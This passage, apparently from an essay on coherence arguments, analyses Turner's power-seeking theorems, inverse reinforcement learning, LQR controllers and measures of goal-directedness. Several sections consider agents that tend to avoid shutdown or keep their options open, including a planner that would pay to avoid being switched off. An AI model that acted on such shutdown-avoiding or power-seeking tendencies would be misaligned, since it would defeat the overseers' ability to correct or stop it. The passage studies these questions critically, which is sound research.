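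As in Shah's construction, this works for any policy, provided that the reward at each step outweighs everything that comes later. One can also start from the values. As a discussion under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains, any value function $V$ at all can result from some choice of short-term rewards. We just solve the Bellman equation for the reward,

$$r(s,a,t)=V(s,t)-V(s',t+1),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. With $r$ set to zero everywhere, $V$ has to satisfy the equation without this help, and most functions don't.

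Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer the vacuity objection. In their view, coherence has content when the utility is over something far from the decision, such as a final state many steps later, and was never about whether a system maximizes some utility function over anything. If an incoherent system maximizes anything, they argue, short-range objectives must dominate what it maximizes. They compare this to electric fields, where charges in the right places can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in a region with no charges.

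However, rewards along the way don't always make the description empty. The 2 points depended on which city the traveler came from as well as on where they arrived. A fixed cost on cities, added up over the trip, depends only on where they arrive, and we saw that the circle is then optimal only if all three cities have the same cost. A cost that changes over time could make the circle the only optimal route from San Francisco, if it were low for San Jose after the first leg, for Berkeley after the second and for San Francisco after the third. So for a planner that adds up costs, we also have to check whether the cost can change from step to step and whether it depends on anything besides the state.

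### Uncertainty, and paths that never meet

Wentworth and Lorell consider the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They could easily add randomness to how states follow one another. But uncertainty about which state the agent is in now "completely destroys the proof", because assigning values to earlier states in this way no longer makes sense. They are less worried that real agents are only roughly optimal. If an agent comes within some margin of the best possible result, an inconsistent choice between A and B shows that the values of A and B differ by at most about that margin.

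In the comments under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out another case in which the theorem excludes nothing. If the agent always starts in the same state and paths never rejoin after they split, there is at most one way to reach any final state. Whatever path the agent takes is therefore the best way to reach the state it ends in. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct.

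Another commenter gave the example of a building with two doors and two prize rooms. An agent that prefers one room to the other will not go to room A from the front door and room B from the side door. But if the state also records which door the agent used, reaching room A by each door gives a different state. A bonus for histories in which the agent went straight ahead then makes it optimal to go to a different room from each door. The cities work the same way. Three legs from San Francisco can lead to three final cities, but if the state includes the route, they lead to 27 final states, any of which could be the best. The sunburned traveler example makes the same point without the theorem.

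Byrnes thinks that in practice different paths do lead to the same state, as far as anyone can measure. Given the laws of physics, a preference for never using one's little finger might be equivalent to an absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050, but he considers this an irrelevant technicality. Another commenter wrote that "the territory has no cycles but any map of it does". That seems right, but then how much the theorem excludes depends on how someone chooses to draw the map.

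keith_wynroe, a commenter who accepted the theorem, pressed this point. Any system can be described as optimizing something far away if we may choose how to describe the faraway region after seeing what the system does to it. And if only some utility functions are dangerous, someone still has to argue that a superintelligence will have one of those. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs no list of resources that the agent cares about, only a notion of space and time. This explains where the goal has to be. It doesn't settle how finely to describe what is there, and the prize rooms show that the theorem depends on that too.

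A reader of Ngo's essay had proposed settling it by treating two trajectories as the same outcome whenever no optimization process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody trains robots to twitch in one exact random sequence, so that sequence would count as the same outcome as many others, and no utility function could single it out. This fits Yudkowsky's argument well, since a training process can only remove the faults it detects. But to apply the proposal, we would need to know which trajectories every such process might distinguish, and coherence theorems don't help answer that empirical question.

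### How a planner settles which differences count

With a planner, we don't need to know any of that, because the machine contains a description of the world. A planner with a camera usually has an encoder, which turns observations into the state $s$ used by the world model and the cost function. If two situations have the same encoding, every plan has the same predicted cost in both, so the planner has no basis for treating them differently. An encoder that outputs only the name of the city gives San Francisco the same encoding before and after the trip, even if the trip caused a sunburn.

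The cost function can also ignore some differences that the encoder records. The encoder may record the sunburn because it helps the model predict whether the traveler will look for shade, while the cost depends only on the city. The engineer has settled which differences count before the machine makes any choices. The vacuity objection assumed we could redraw outcomes after seeing the behavior, but here we can't do that without changing the machine. This answers Ngo's point that no state ever recurs exactly. It doesn't show that the engineer drew the right distinctions, but we can check which ones the machine draws by running both situations through the encoder and the cost function.

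Leaving a detail out of the encoding is riskier than leaving it out of the cost function. Suppose the encoding omits money and the traveler has $50 left. The planner predicts that the traveler can travel two more legs, but the traveler is stranded after one. Situations that differ only in money look identical to the planner but lead to different outcomes, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the current state and action determine the next state. If the encoding includes money and the cost function ignores it, the planner still gives money no weight in itself, but it can predict when the money will run out.

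The encoding is often learned in training rather than chosen deliberately. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, point out that deep reinforcement learning agents construct their own states, and that these may never become Markov, meaning they may never contain everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. A learned encoding is also typically a long list of numbers that hardly ever repeats exactly, so the useful version of the theorem for such a planner is the approximate one, in which two visits to San Francisco count as nearly the same if their costs are nearly the same. If the encoding reacted strongly to rustling leaves, and the cost depended on that reaction, Ngo's problem would come back. But we could discover this by testing the encoder on pictures of leaves, without inferring it from the robot's choices.

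None of this helps a writer who wants a book to be read every year for a thousand years. If the records are gone, no encoding of the world at one moment can show whether someone read the book in every earlier year. An engineer could add to the state a counter that goes up by one each year someone reads the book, and base the cost on the final count. But then situations that differ only in their past become different states, so fewer paths lead to the same state and the theorem rules out less. If the state included the complete history, the theorem would rule out nothing.

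The planner would also be optimizing the counter's value, which might not match what happened. Byrnes considers an agent that cares about what a ledger of history contains on January 1, 2050. It could do whatever it liked for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If no one could tamper with the ledger, he would regard this setup as a way of building an agent with preferences over trajectories, not as a goal about the distant future. Shah's musician example has the same problem. If a planner's cost depended on a stored record that the earlier part of the song had been played, a false record would lower the cost as much as a true one.

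Costs added along the way can match the author's goal more closely. If the engineer adds a cost of 1 for every year in which nobody reads the book, the total is zero exactly when the author's goal is met. The two goals still differ slightly, because after a single year without readers the author has failed for good, but the planner would keep trying to find readers for the remaining years.

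## A linear controller with a quadratic cost

Costs that add up over time, like the one for each year in which nobody reads the book, are standard in engineering. An autopilot's designer might assign a cost to every moment the plane is off course and to every movement of its controls. For one family of such costs, control theory gives an exact test of whether a behavior minimizes any of them. We can therefore tell which behaviors this family rules out, even when we don't know how large each cost is.

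### The linear-quadratic regulator

A linear-quadratic regulator is a controller that keeps a system near a target at the lowest total cost. The system is linear because its rate of change is a weighted sum of its state and the control input, and the cost is quadratic because it adds up squares of the state and the input. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet. The state describes how far the plane's two velocities, pitch and pitch rate are from steady flight, and the controller adjusts the elevator and the thrust.

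A system with one state variable and one input is enough to show how this works:

$$x'=x+u.$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from the target, $x'$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the controller's push. With no push, the deviation grows exponentially, roughly as a balanced broom tips over. A simple controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, $u=-kx$, where $k$ is called the gain. The deviation then follows $x'=(1-k)x$, so it decays to zero for any gain above 1.

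The cost is

$$J=\int_0^\infty (qx^2+ru^2)\,dt,$$

where $q$ is the price of deviation and $r$ is the price of effort, both positive. If the deviation starts at $x_0$, it shrinks as $x_0e^{-(k-1)t}$, and the integral comes to

$$J=x_0^2\,\frac{q+rk^2}{2(k-1)}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $k^2-2k=q/r$, so the best gain is

$$k^*=1+\sqrt{1+q/r}.$$

Since $q/r$ is positive, the square root is more than 1 and the best gain is always more than 2. A gain of 1.5 stabilizes the system but is not optimal for any positive weights $q$ and $r$. It applies weaker control than a gain of 2 at any given deviation, but for so much longer that its total squared effort is $2.25x_0^2$, against $2x_0^2$. Its total squared deviation is also twice as large. The gain of 2 does better on both counts, so a gain of 1.5 is a dominated strategy in the same sense as the diner's trades in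 the money pump.

We can also use the formula to find $q/r$ from the gain. If we see a gain of 3 and know that the controller minimizes some cost of this form, then $q/r$ must be $3^2-2\times3=3$, so the cost weights squared deviation three times as heavily as squared effort.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Rudolf Kalman posed the general version of this backward question in a 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* Given a linear controller that stabilizes a linear system, is there any quadratic cost that it minimizes? For systems with one input, his condition is roughly that feedback must not increase the system's response to a sine-wave disturbance of any frequency.

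In the example, feedback multiplies the response at frequency $\omega$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+1}{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}},$$

which is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when $k$ is at least 2. (A gain of exactly 2 is the borderline case, where deviation is free.) A constant push of size $d$ is the slowest disturbance of all. Without feedback, it moves the system's balance point a distance $d$ from the target. With a gain of 3 the system settles at a distance of $d/2$, but with a gain of 1.5 it settles at $2d$, so Kalman's condition fails.

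A controller that acts in discrete steps faces a similar restriction. Suppose the deviation doubles at each step without control, so that $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, and the controller again applies $u_t=-kx_t$. Any gain between 1 and 3 stabilizes this system, but the discrete-time test that Palan and colleagues use shows that only gains between 1.5 and 2 minimize a sum of $qx^2+ru^2$ for some positive $q$ and $r$. Gains above 2 fail because they use extra effort to push the system past the target. Assuming a quadratic cost therefore excludes three quarters of the range of stabilizing gains.

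Palan and colleagues used this restriction to learn a controller from a few noisy expert demonstrations. They required the learned controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost, but did not specify which one. In tests on randomly generated systems with four state variables and two inputs, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller that failed to stabilize the system and so had infinite cost, while fitting with the constraint never did. The constraint could help in this way only because it excluded some controllers.

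The assumption can also be false. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that the constraint can bias the search when the expert's controller isn't optimal for any such cost. If an expert steered our system with a gain of 1.5, the constraint would push the estimate up to 2 or more, no matter how many demonstrations we collected. This bias is a drawback of the method, but also a sign that the assumption has content.

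### A cost that every gain minimizes

Now suppose that the cost may also contain the product of the state and the input. For any gain $k$, consider

$$\int_0^\infty (u+kx)^2\,dt=\int_0^\infty (u^2+2kxu+k^2x^2)\,dt.$$

The controller $u=-kx$ makes the integrand zero at every moment, which is the lowest value a square can take. So a gain of 1.5 is now optimal for some cost. The same is true of a gain of 0, which does nothing while the deviation grows, and a gain of $-5$, which makes it grow faster. This is essentially Shah's construction for the twitching robot, with a penalty that grows with the size of the departure.

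Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost, provided the cost may include a cross term between state and control. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal memory.

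It may seem odd that one extra term can do so much. The reason is that $x^2$ changes at the rate $2xx'=2x^2+2xu$. Multiplying this rate by $k$ and subtracting it from the new cost removes the cross term:

$$(u+kx)^2-k\,\frac{d(x^2)}{dt}=u^2+k(k-2)x^2.$$

For any controller that brings the deviation to zero, the subtracted term integrates to $-kx_0^2$, whatever path the deviation takes. The two costs therefore rank all such controllers in the same order. With $k=3$, the right-hand side is $u^2+3x^2$, the ordinary cost that we inferred from a gain of 3. With $k=1.5$, it is $u^2-0.75x^2$, so being off target lowers the cost. We had excluded the gain of 1.5 by requiring that deviation raise the cost, and the cross term let us drop that requirement without noticing.

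Even with the cross term, quadratic costs rule out some behavior. If they put positive weight on effort, the optimal controller for a linear system is linear, so a thermostat that switches between fully on and fully off minimizes none of these costs. To include the thermostat, we would have to allow the cost $(u-\pi(x))^2$ for any function $\pi$, and then every rule based on the current state would minimize some cost.

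### Inferring a cost from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to recover an agent's reward function from its behavior. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies tie. To narrow the set, Ng and Russell look for a reward under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose, but the behavior doesn't show that the agent's own reward has this property. For the controller, the all-zero reward corresponds to $q=r=0$, so our result about gains below 2 depended on effort having a positive weight.

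Reward shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* credit the analysis to a 1999 paper by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. Shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward for each move. If San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley have potentials of 0, 5 and 2, then the three legs of the traveler's circle add 5, $-3$ and $-2$, which sum to zero. In general, the total added reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. With discounting, where later rewards count for less, the added reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, and over an unlimited future the discounted total depends only on the starting state. The optimal policies stay the same although the reward for almost every move has changed. Our subtraction of $k\,d(x^2)/dt$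 was shaping with a potential proportional to $x^2$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. They offer a way to overcome this in problems with entropy regularization, where the agent also gains from keeping its choices partly random. Unlike an agent that always takes the best action, such an agent reveals information through its inferior choices, because it makes slightly worse choices more often than much worse ones.

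The general problem is harder than the one-variable case. Palan and colleagues point out that in general the quadratic cost behind a linear controller is not unique, even ignoring its overall scale. In the 747 example, the cost has 13 weights on the squares and products of the four state variables and on those of the two inputs, or 12 if we ignore scale. The controller has only eight gains, so even observing it perfectly would usually leave many possible costs.

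The inference also depends on what the controller's designer believed about the system. If the designer assumed the law $x'=ax+u$, a gain of $k$ implies $q/r=k(k-2a)$. A gain of 3 then implies $q/r=3$ when $a=1$, but $q/r=9$ when $a=0$. If the designer used the wrong value of $a$ and we used the right one, we would infer the wrong ratio even if we measured the gain perfectly.

Testing the controller in many different systems could identify its cost function only if we already knew how it turns costs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when an agent's degree of rationality is unknown, no observation can uniquely separate the planning algorithm and reward function that together produce its behavior. A controller with a gain of 3 might pick the plan with the lowest value of $u^2+3x^2$. It might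 instead have the reversed cost $-(u^2+3x^2)$ and pick the plan that maximizes it. The two would act identically in every system we could build.

The perverse planner is barely more complicated, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not single out the true pair. Someone who acted on the preferences inferred from some of the rival explanations would do very badly by the agent's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some normative assumptions, for instance about which behavior counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't supply.

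### Reading the cost from the code

When the cost is written in the planner's code, we don't have to make this inference. We can see whether the cost is $u^2+3x^2$ or $(u+3x)^2$, whether the search minimizes or maximizes it, and what model the search uses. The code specifies one planner and one cost, although the engineer may have made a mistake in either.

The difference between the two costs matters most when the system changes. In $x'=x+u$, both lead to a gain of 3. If an engineer moves the two planners to a faster-growing system, $x'=4x+u$, and updates their models, the planner with the cost $u^2+3x^2$ switches to a gain of $4+\sqrt{19}$, or about 8.4, and brings the deviation to zero. The planner with the cost $(u+3x)^2$ keeps its gain of 3, and its cost stays at zero, the minimum, while the deviation grows without limit. This cost is explicit, but it measures only whether the planner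 follows the fixed rule $u=-3x$.

Many working regulators contain neither cost. The engineer solves for the gain in advance, and the machine multiplies its measured deviation by $-3$. It keeps that gain when the system changes, whatever cost the engineer had in mind. A model predictive controller, by contrast, recomputes its plan from a cost and a model as it runs, and is a planner in the full sense.

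Whether such a planner would favor staying on depends on its model of the system as well as its cost. Like the corridor robot's model, $x'=x+u$ contains no switched-off state. Suppose we add one, in which $u$ stays at zero from then on, and use the cost $u^2+3x^2$. Unless the deviation is exactly zero, being switched off now has infinite predicted cost, so the planner would accept any finite cost to prevent it. But if the system is $x'=-x+u$, the deviation dies out by itself. Being switched off at $x_0$ costs $1.5x_0^2$ and staying on costs $x_0^2$, so preventing the shutdown is worth at most $0.5x_0^2$. Preventing it is worth nothing once the deviation reaches zero, if the planner predicts no further disturbances. Neither model includes fuel or any limit on the push, so the planner has nothing to stockpile.

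### Uniform reward sampling

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no cost function that we can read in this way. The training reward is written down, but Levine cautions that the trained agent may effectively maximize a different utility. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how goal-directed a policy is without first knowing its goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, develop the idea of scoring a policy by how readily random rewards produce it. In uniform reward sampling, we draw a reward for each possible transition between states, uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and then pick an optimal policy for those rewards. In uniform policy sampling, we simply pick a policy at random. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

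$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{reward sampling})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{policy sampling})}.$$

When we drew random values for the traveler's three final cities, each policy that always heads for one city was optimal with probability $1/3$. Its probability under policy sampling is $1/27$, so it scores 9. But if we draw a separate reward for each of the nine possible trips, as the paper's definition allows, the best destination from one city doesn't depend on the best destination from another. All 27 policies are then equally likely, and each scores 1. With rewards on transitions, this measure can distinguish between policies only when the agent looks further ahead, so that its choices in different places depend on the same later rewards.

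Computing these probabilities directly is impractical in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that the policy came from reward sampling, the score is $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. They also use a version with sparse rewards, in which most transitions have zero reward. They treat sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, reasoning that a goal is simpler if it concerns only a few transitions.

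They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. Every state had a self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. The best clue that a policy came from optimizing a sparse reward was how rarely it used these self-loops. The next best was how many onward moves were available from the states it visited. Policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to stay put less and keep more moves available, as Alex Turner and colleagues had predicted in earlier work on power-seeking. A simple logistic classifier did about as well as a small neural network.

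This is some evidence that optimal policies for random goals tend to keep their options open, at least in small artificial worlds. It is much weaker evidence about any particular written cost. The linear regulator, for example, moves to zero and stays there, in a self-loop, because its cost is lowest at zero.

Xu and Rivera also extended the method to language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems, with a training signal from every token (a word or part of a word) or from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked them correctly by how sparse that signal was, even when their training data came from a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace. The experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on fewer tokens is more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

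### Other measures of goal-directedness

Another approach measures how much a hypothesis about a goal improves our predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and runs toward it 80% of the time. If we assume that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, our best prediction assigns its moves an average log-probability of $-0.50$. Guessing at random gives $-0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away would also score 0.69, because its behavior is equally predictable from the same utility function with the sign reversed.

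In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to strips up to four squares long. The optimal policy's score for the stated goal fell as the goal became easier, since more policies would have reached it by accident. So success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. Similarly, if many controllers minimize a cost, we can infer little from that cost about which controller we will see.

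The measure depends heavily on which variables the utility function may use. If the function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goals over other variables, such as states. This restriction resembles our refusal to allow the cross term. But a policy can look aimless if it pursues something we didn't think to include.

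Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a team that included Shah, avoid the problem of inferring a goal by stating one in the prompt. They ask how fully a model uses its abilities to reach it:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

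For example, they asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They separately tested how well each model could estimate a height, and used the errors to simulate the tower it could have built. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of their own abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The measure separates effort from skill quite well, but we can't tell from a low score whether the model was pursuing some other goal or none.

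Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more skeptical of behavioral measures in general. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as arguing that these measures falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) nonetheless proposes a behavioral rubric for regulating AI systems. It scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, and uses the combined score to decide how much oversight the system needs. The rubric may work as a rule for oversight, since it makes no claim about what the system really wants.

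Arghal and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. A planner whose cost function was the number of steps to the goal would never detour for a useless key. But the trials with the door would not have been enough to distinguish such a planner from an agent that also favored picking up keys.

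Arghal and colleagues found that the network contained a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with traces of planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look like mistakes on the real grid may make sense on the map. Looking inside the network therefore helps separate errors in a world model from a lack of interest in the goal, which is often impossible from behavior alone. But the map and planned moves don't amount to a cost function, and the probes did not recover any ranking of outcomes that would explain the 17%.

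## A camera agent with three kinds of utility function

Xu and Rivera's finding that policies for random goals tend to keep their options open fits a series of theorems by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and several co-authors. In 2021, Turner gave an example showing how much these theorems depend on the domain of the utility function. An agent in a very simple world may have no tendency to stay alive, an overwhelming one or a moderate one. The world and the agent's abilities are the same in all three cases, which differ only in what the utility function assigns numbers to.

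### The fatal pixel

The agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam. At each of 50 steps, it picks one pixel to flip, from black to white or back, and then sees the new image. Suppose the image has four pixels, all black at the start. If the agent flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and the image stays frozen with one white pixel whatever the agent does afterward. If it flips any other pixel first, it survives, even if it flips pixel 1 later.

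An agent that starts with pixel 2 has 49 steps left and four choices at each. Each sequence of choices produces a different sequence of images, so the agent can produce $4^{49}$ image sequences, or about $3\times10^{29}$. An agent that starts with pixel 1 can produce only one image sequence.

Suppose first that utility depends on the complete history of actions and images. The dead agent continues to choose pixels, and these choices are part of the history even though they have no effect. Either first move can therefore be followed by $4^{49}$ histories. For every utility function that makes dying best, we can swap the values of the two sets of histories to get one that makes starting with pixel 2 best. Neither first move has an advantage, and Turner concludes that optimal behavior for such functions will tend to look like random twitching. Shah used the same domain for the twitching robot.

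Now suppose that utility depends only on the images. Dying leads to one history, while starting with pixel 2 can lead to any of $4^{49}$. Turner calls the different ways of reassigning a utility function's values among these histories its permuted variants. For any utility function, starting with pixel 2 is at least as good as dying for at least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ of its permuted variants. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the share is $10^{196}/(10^{196}+1)$.

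In the third case, the agent gets a reward for each state it is in. A state consists of the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive. After the last step, the agent stays in its final state forever. Because it maximizes its average reward per step, only that final state matters. Turner counts one final state for a dead agent and 16 for a living one, one for each pattern of four pixels, so survival is optimal for at least 16/17 of the variants. The count of 16 is too high, because the agent has to flip one pixel at every step. After 50 flips, the number of white pixels is even, so only eight patterns are possible and the share falls to 8/9.

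| Domain of the utility function | Outcomes after the fatal flip | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Variants for which flipping pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | No tendency either way |
| Images only | 1 | $4^{49}$ | At least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ |
| Final state | 1 | 16 by Turner's count, 8 if every step flips a pixel | At least 16/17, or 8/9 |

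The tendency is weaker for states than for series of images because a longer episode multiplies the possible series but adds no new final images. Turner therefore suggests that giving a very capable agent a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function over states.

The same reasoning applies to losing some control without dying. If a first move left the agent able to flip only two of the four pixels, it could still produce $2^{49}$ series of images. The set available to an unrestricted agent has room for $2^{49}$ non-overlapping copies of that set, so keeping full control is optimal for at least $2^{49}/(2^{49}+1)$ of the variants.

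The result for actions and images holds only if the dead agent keeps choosing actions. If death ended the record, there would be only one history after the fatal flip, and survival would have the same advantage as when utility depends on images alone. That advantage can disappear even if utility still depends only on images. Turner notes that we can include the agent's last action in its next observation. A small display in the corner of the image, showing which pixel the agent last chose, would be enough to remove the advantage.

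### The permutation argument

Another of Turner's 2021 posts, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, explains these fractions with a smaller example. An agent can take a candy now, or it can wait and then choose between a chocolate and a hug. Suppose the three are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The candy is best in two of the six possible orders, so waiting is optimal in the other four, or two thirds.

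The general proof works by swapping values between options. If a utility function makes the candy strictly best, swapping the values of the candy and the chocolate makes the chocolate best, and swapping those of the candy and the hug makes the hug best. Each variant that favors the candy therefore gives two variants that favor waiting, and no two candy variants give the same one. In general, if the options after one action contain $n$ separate copies of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the variants of every utility function.

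This proof compares the variants of one utility function with each other, without assuming any probability distribution over utility functions. We get a probability only if we then assume that the agent is equally likely to have any of the variants.

The theorems apply only when the copies match exactly. A commenter asked Turner about a case where every option after one action gives an equal chance of three outcomes, while every option after the other gives an equal chance of two. Relabeling outcomes can't turn a three-way lottery into a two-way one. Turner agreed that the theorems don't apply there and added that a result covering every such case would prove too much.

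The first of these theorems appeared in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for agents that observe the full state of a finite world. They measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. In the notation of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the definition is

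$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can no longer influence. Suppose the agent keeps whichever treat it picks forever, and that the reward for each is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The power of having the candy is then 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of waiting is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

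### Coherence inherits the tendency

Turner also applied this to coherence arguments. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each coherent ranking of lotteries corresponds to a utility function, and relabeling the outcomes in the ranking relabels them the same way in the utility function. The share of coherent rankings that favor survival therefore equals the share of utility functions that do.

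If we learn that the camera agent has coherent preferences over series of images, we have some evidence that it will avoid the fatal pixel, but learning that it has coherent preferences over histories of actions and images gives us none. This distinction makes the vacuity objection more precise and partly answers it. Coherence over images doesn't rule out dying, because some utility functions make dying best, but it can make dying less likely. Grace thought Shah had overlooked this kind of content.

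The answer assumes that the variants are about equally likely. Giving simpler utility functions more weight would be more natural, and Shah at first expected similar results in that case, because a variant is just the original function plus an instruction to swap some outcomes. Another commenter pointed out that it takes about $k$ bits to specify one of $2^k$ swaps, and each extra bit halves a function's weight, so all $2^k$ variants together may weigh no more than the original. The commenter added that the instruction might also have to describe the whole environment, and Shah retracted the claim. A preference for simplicity might still favor survival, but this argument doesn't show that it does.

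### Scoring by shape and by position

Engineers usually score a few features, such as points in a game, rather than assigning a separate number to each of a trillion states. Turner later examined what happens to the theorems when utility is defined this way.

One example is a small grid where the agent can go left, with two places to end up, or right, with three. Two fits only once into three, so if each place has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of the variants. If the reward instead depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, the left side has one option, a triangle, and the right side has two, a circle and a star. One fits twice into two, so the guaranteed share rises to two thirds.

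Features can also remove the guarantee. In another grid, the agent can go left to the squares $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, or right to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Its reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. If both weights are negative, it does best at $(-1,-1)$, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. This agent would still go left if we added a thousand more squares with positive coordinates on the right. The number of options on each side no longer matters, because swapping the weights can't turn a negative coordinate into a positive one.

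Turner applies this to an agent trained to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, Turner expects the agent to learn to gather it. If all the weights are negative, the agent should learn to throw its resources away and then not care whether it loses. This prediction comes from the signs of the weights, which an engineer would normally know.

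Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence on counting. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave but where it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Accepting this would give us an easy way to make an agent harmless. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same, but then we would have to give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

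Thorstad is right that the environment alone doesn't settle which reply is correct, but a planner's cost function does. If the planner's encoder or cost function treats every kind of sheep-counting alike, all of Dreamland counts as one outcome, just as two triangles count as one shape. If the cost depends on the number of sheep, Dreamland contains many outcomes.

### Most utility functions and the one in the machine

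A larger gap remains even when we know the domain and the features. The theorems are about most of the utility functions in a set, while a planner with an explicit cost function has only one.

Suppose an engineer gives the camera agent a cost equal to the number of white pixels in the final image. Dying leaves one white pixel and a living agent can finish with none, so a planner that looks 50 steps ahead avoids the fatal flip. Now suppose the cost is instead the number of pixels that differ from a target image in which pixel 1 is white and the others are black. Dying now produces the target exactly. A living agent finishes with an even number of white pixels, so its image differs from the target by at least one pixel, and the planner kills itself at the first step. Both costs are short and depend only on the final image. We can tell which machine we have by reading its cost, but not from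 knowing that survival is optimal for 8/9 of the variants.

Thorstad calls this problem the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a relabeling that swaps outcomes in pairs. He imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2. Most ways of shuffling these values would make it avoid shutdown, but "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". The shuffled values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling the person's values would favor a crime, but the person would be no more likely to have turned out a criminal.

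The comparison is persuasive about shuffling, but it doesn't show that training or engineering will select good values. An engineer could easily write the wrong cost function for the camera agent, though the likely mistakes are ones such as a reversed sign, a missing term or a badly chosen target rather than a random permutation of all the values. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how often each mistake occurs and how it would change what the planner does.

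Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose reward functions, so they describe what might happen if designers used no judgment. At most, he argues, they show that designers should use some. Choosing the right function may be hard, but showing that requires a separate argument.

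### Turner's disavowal

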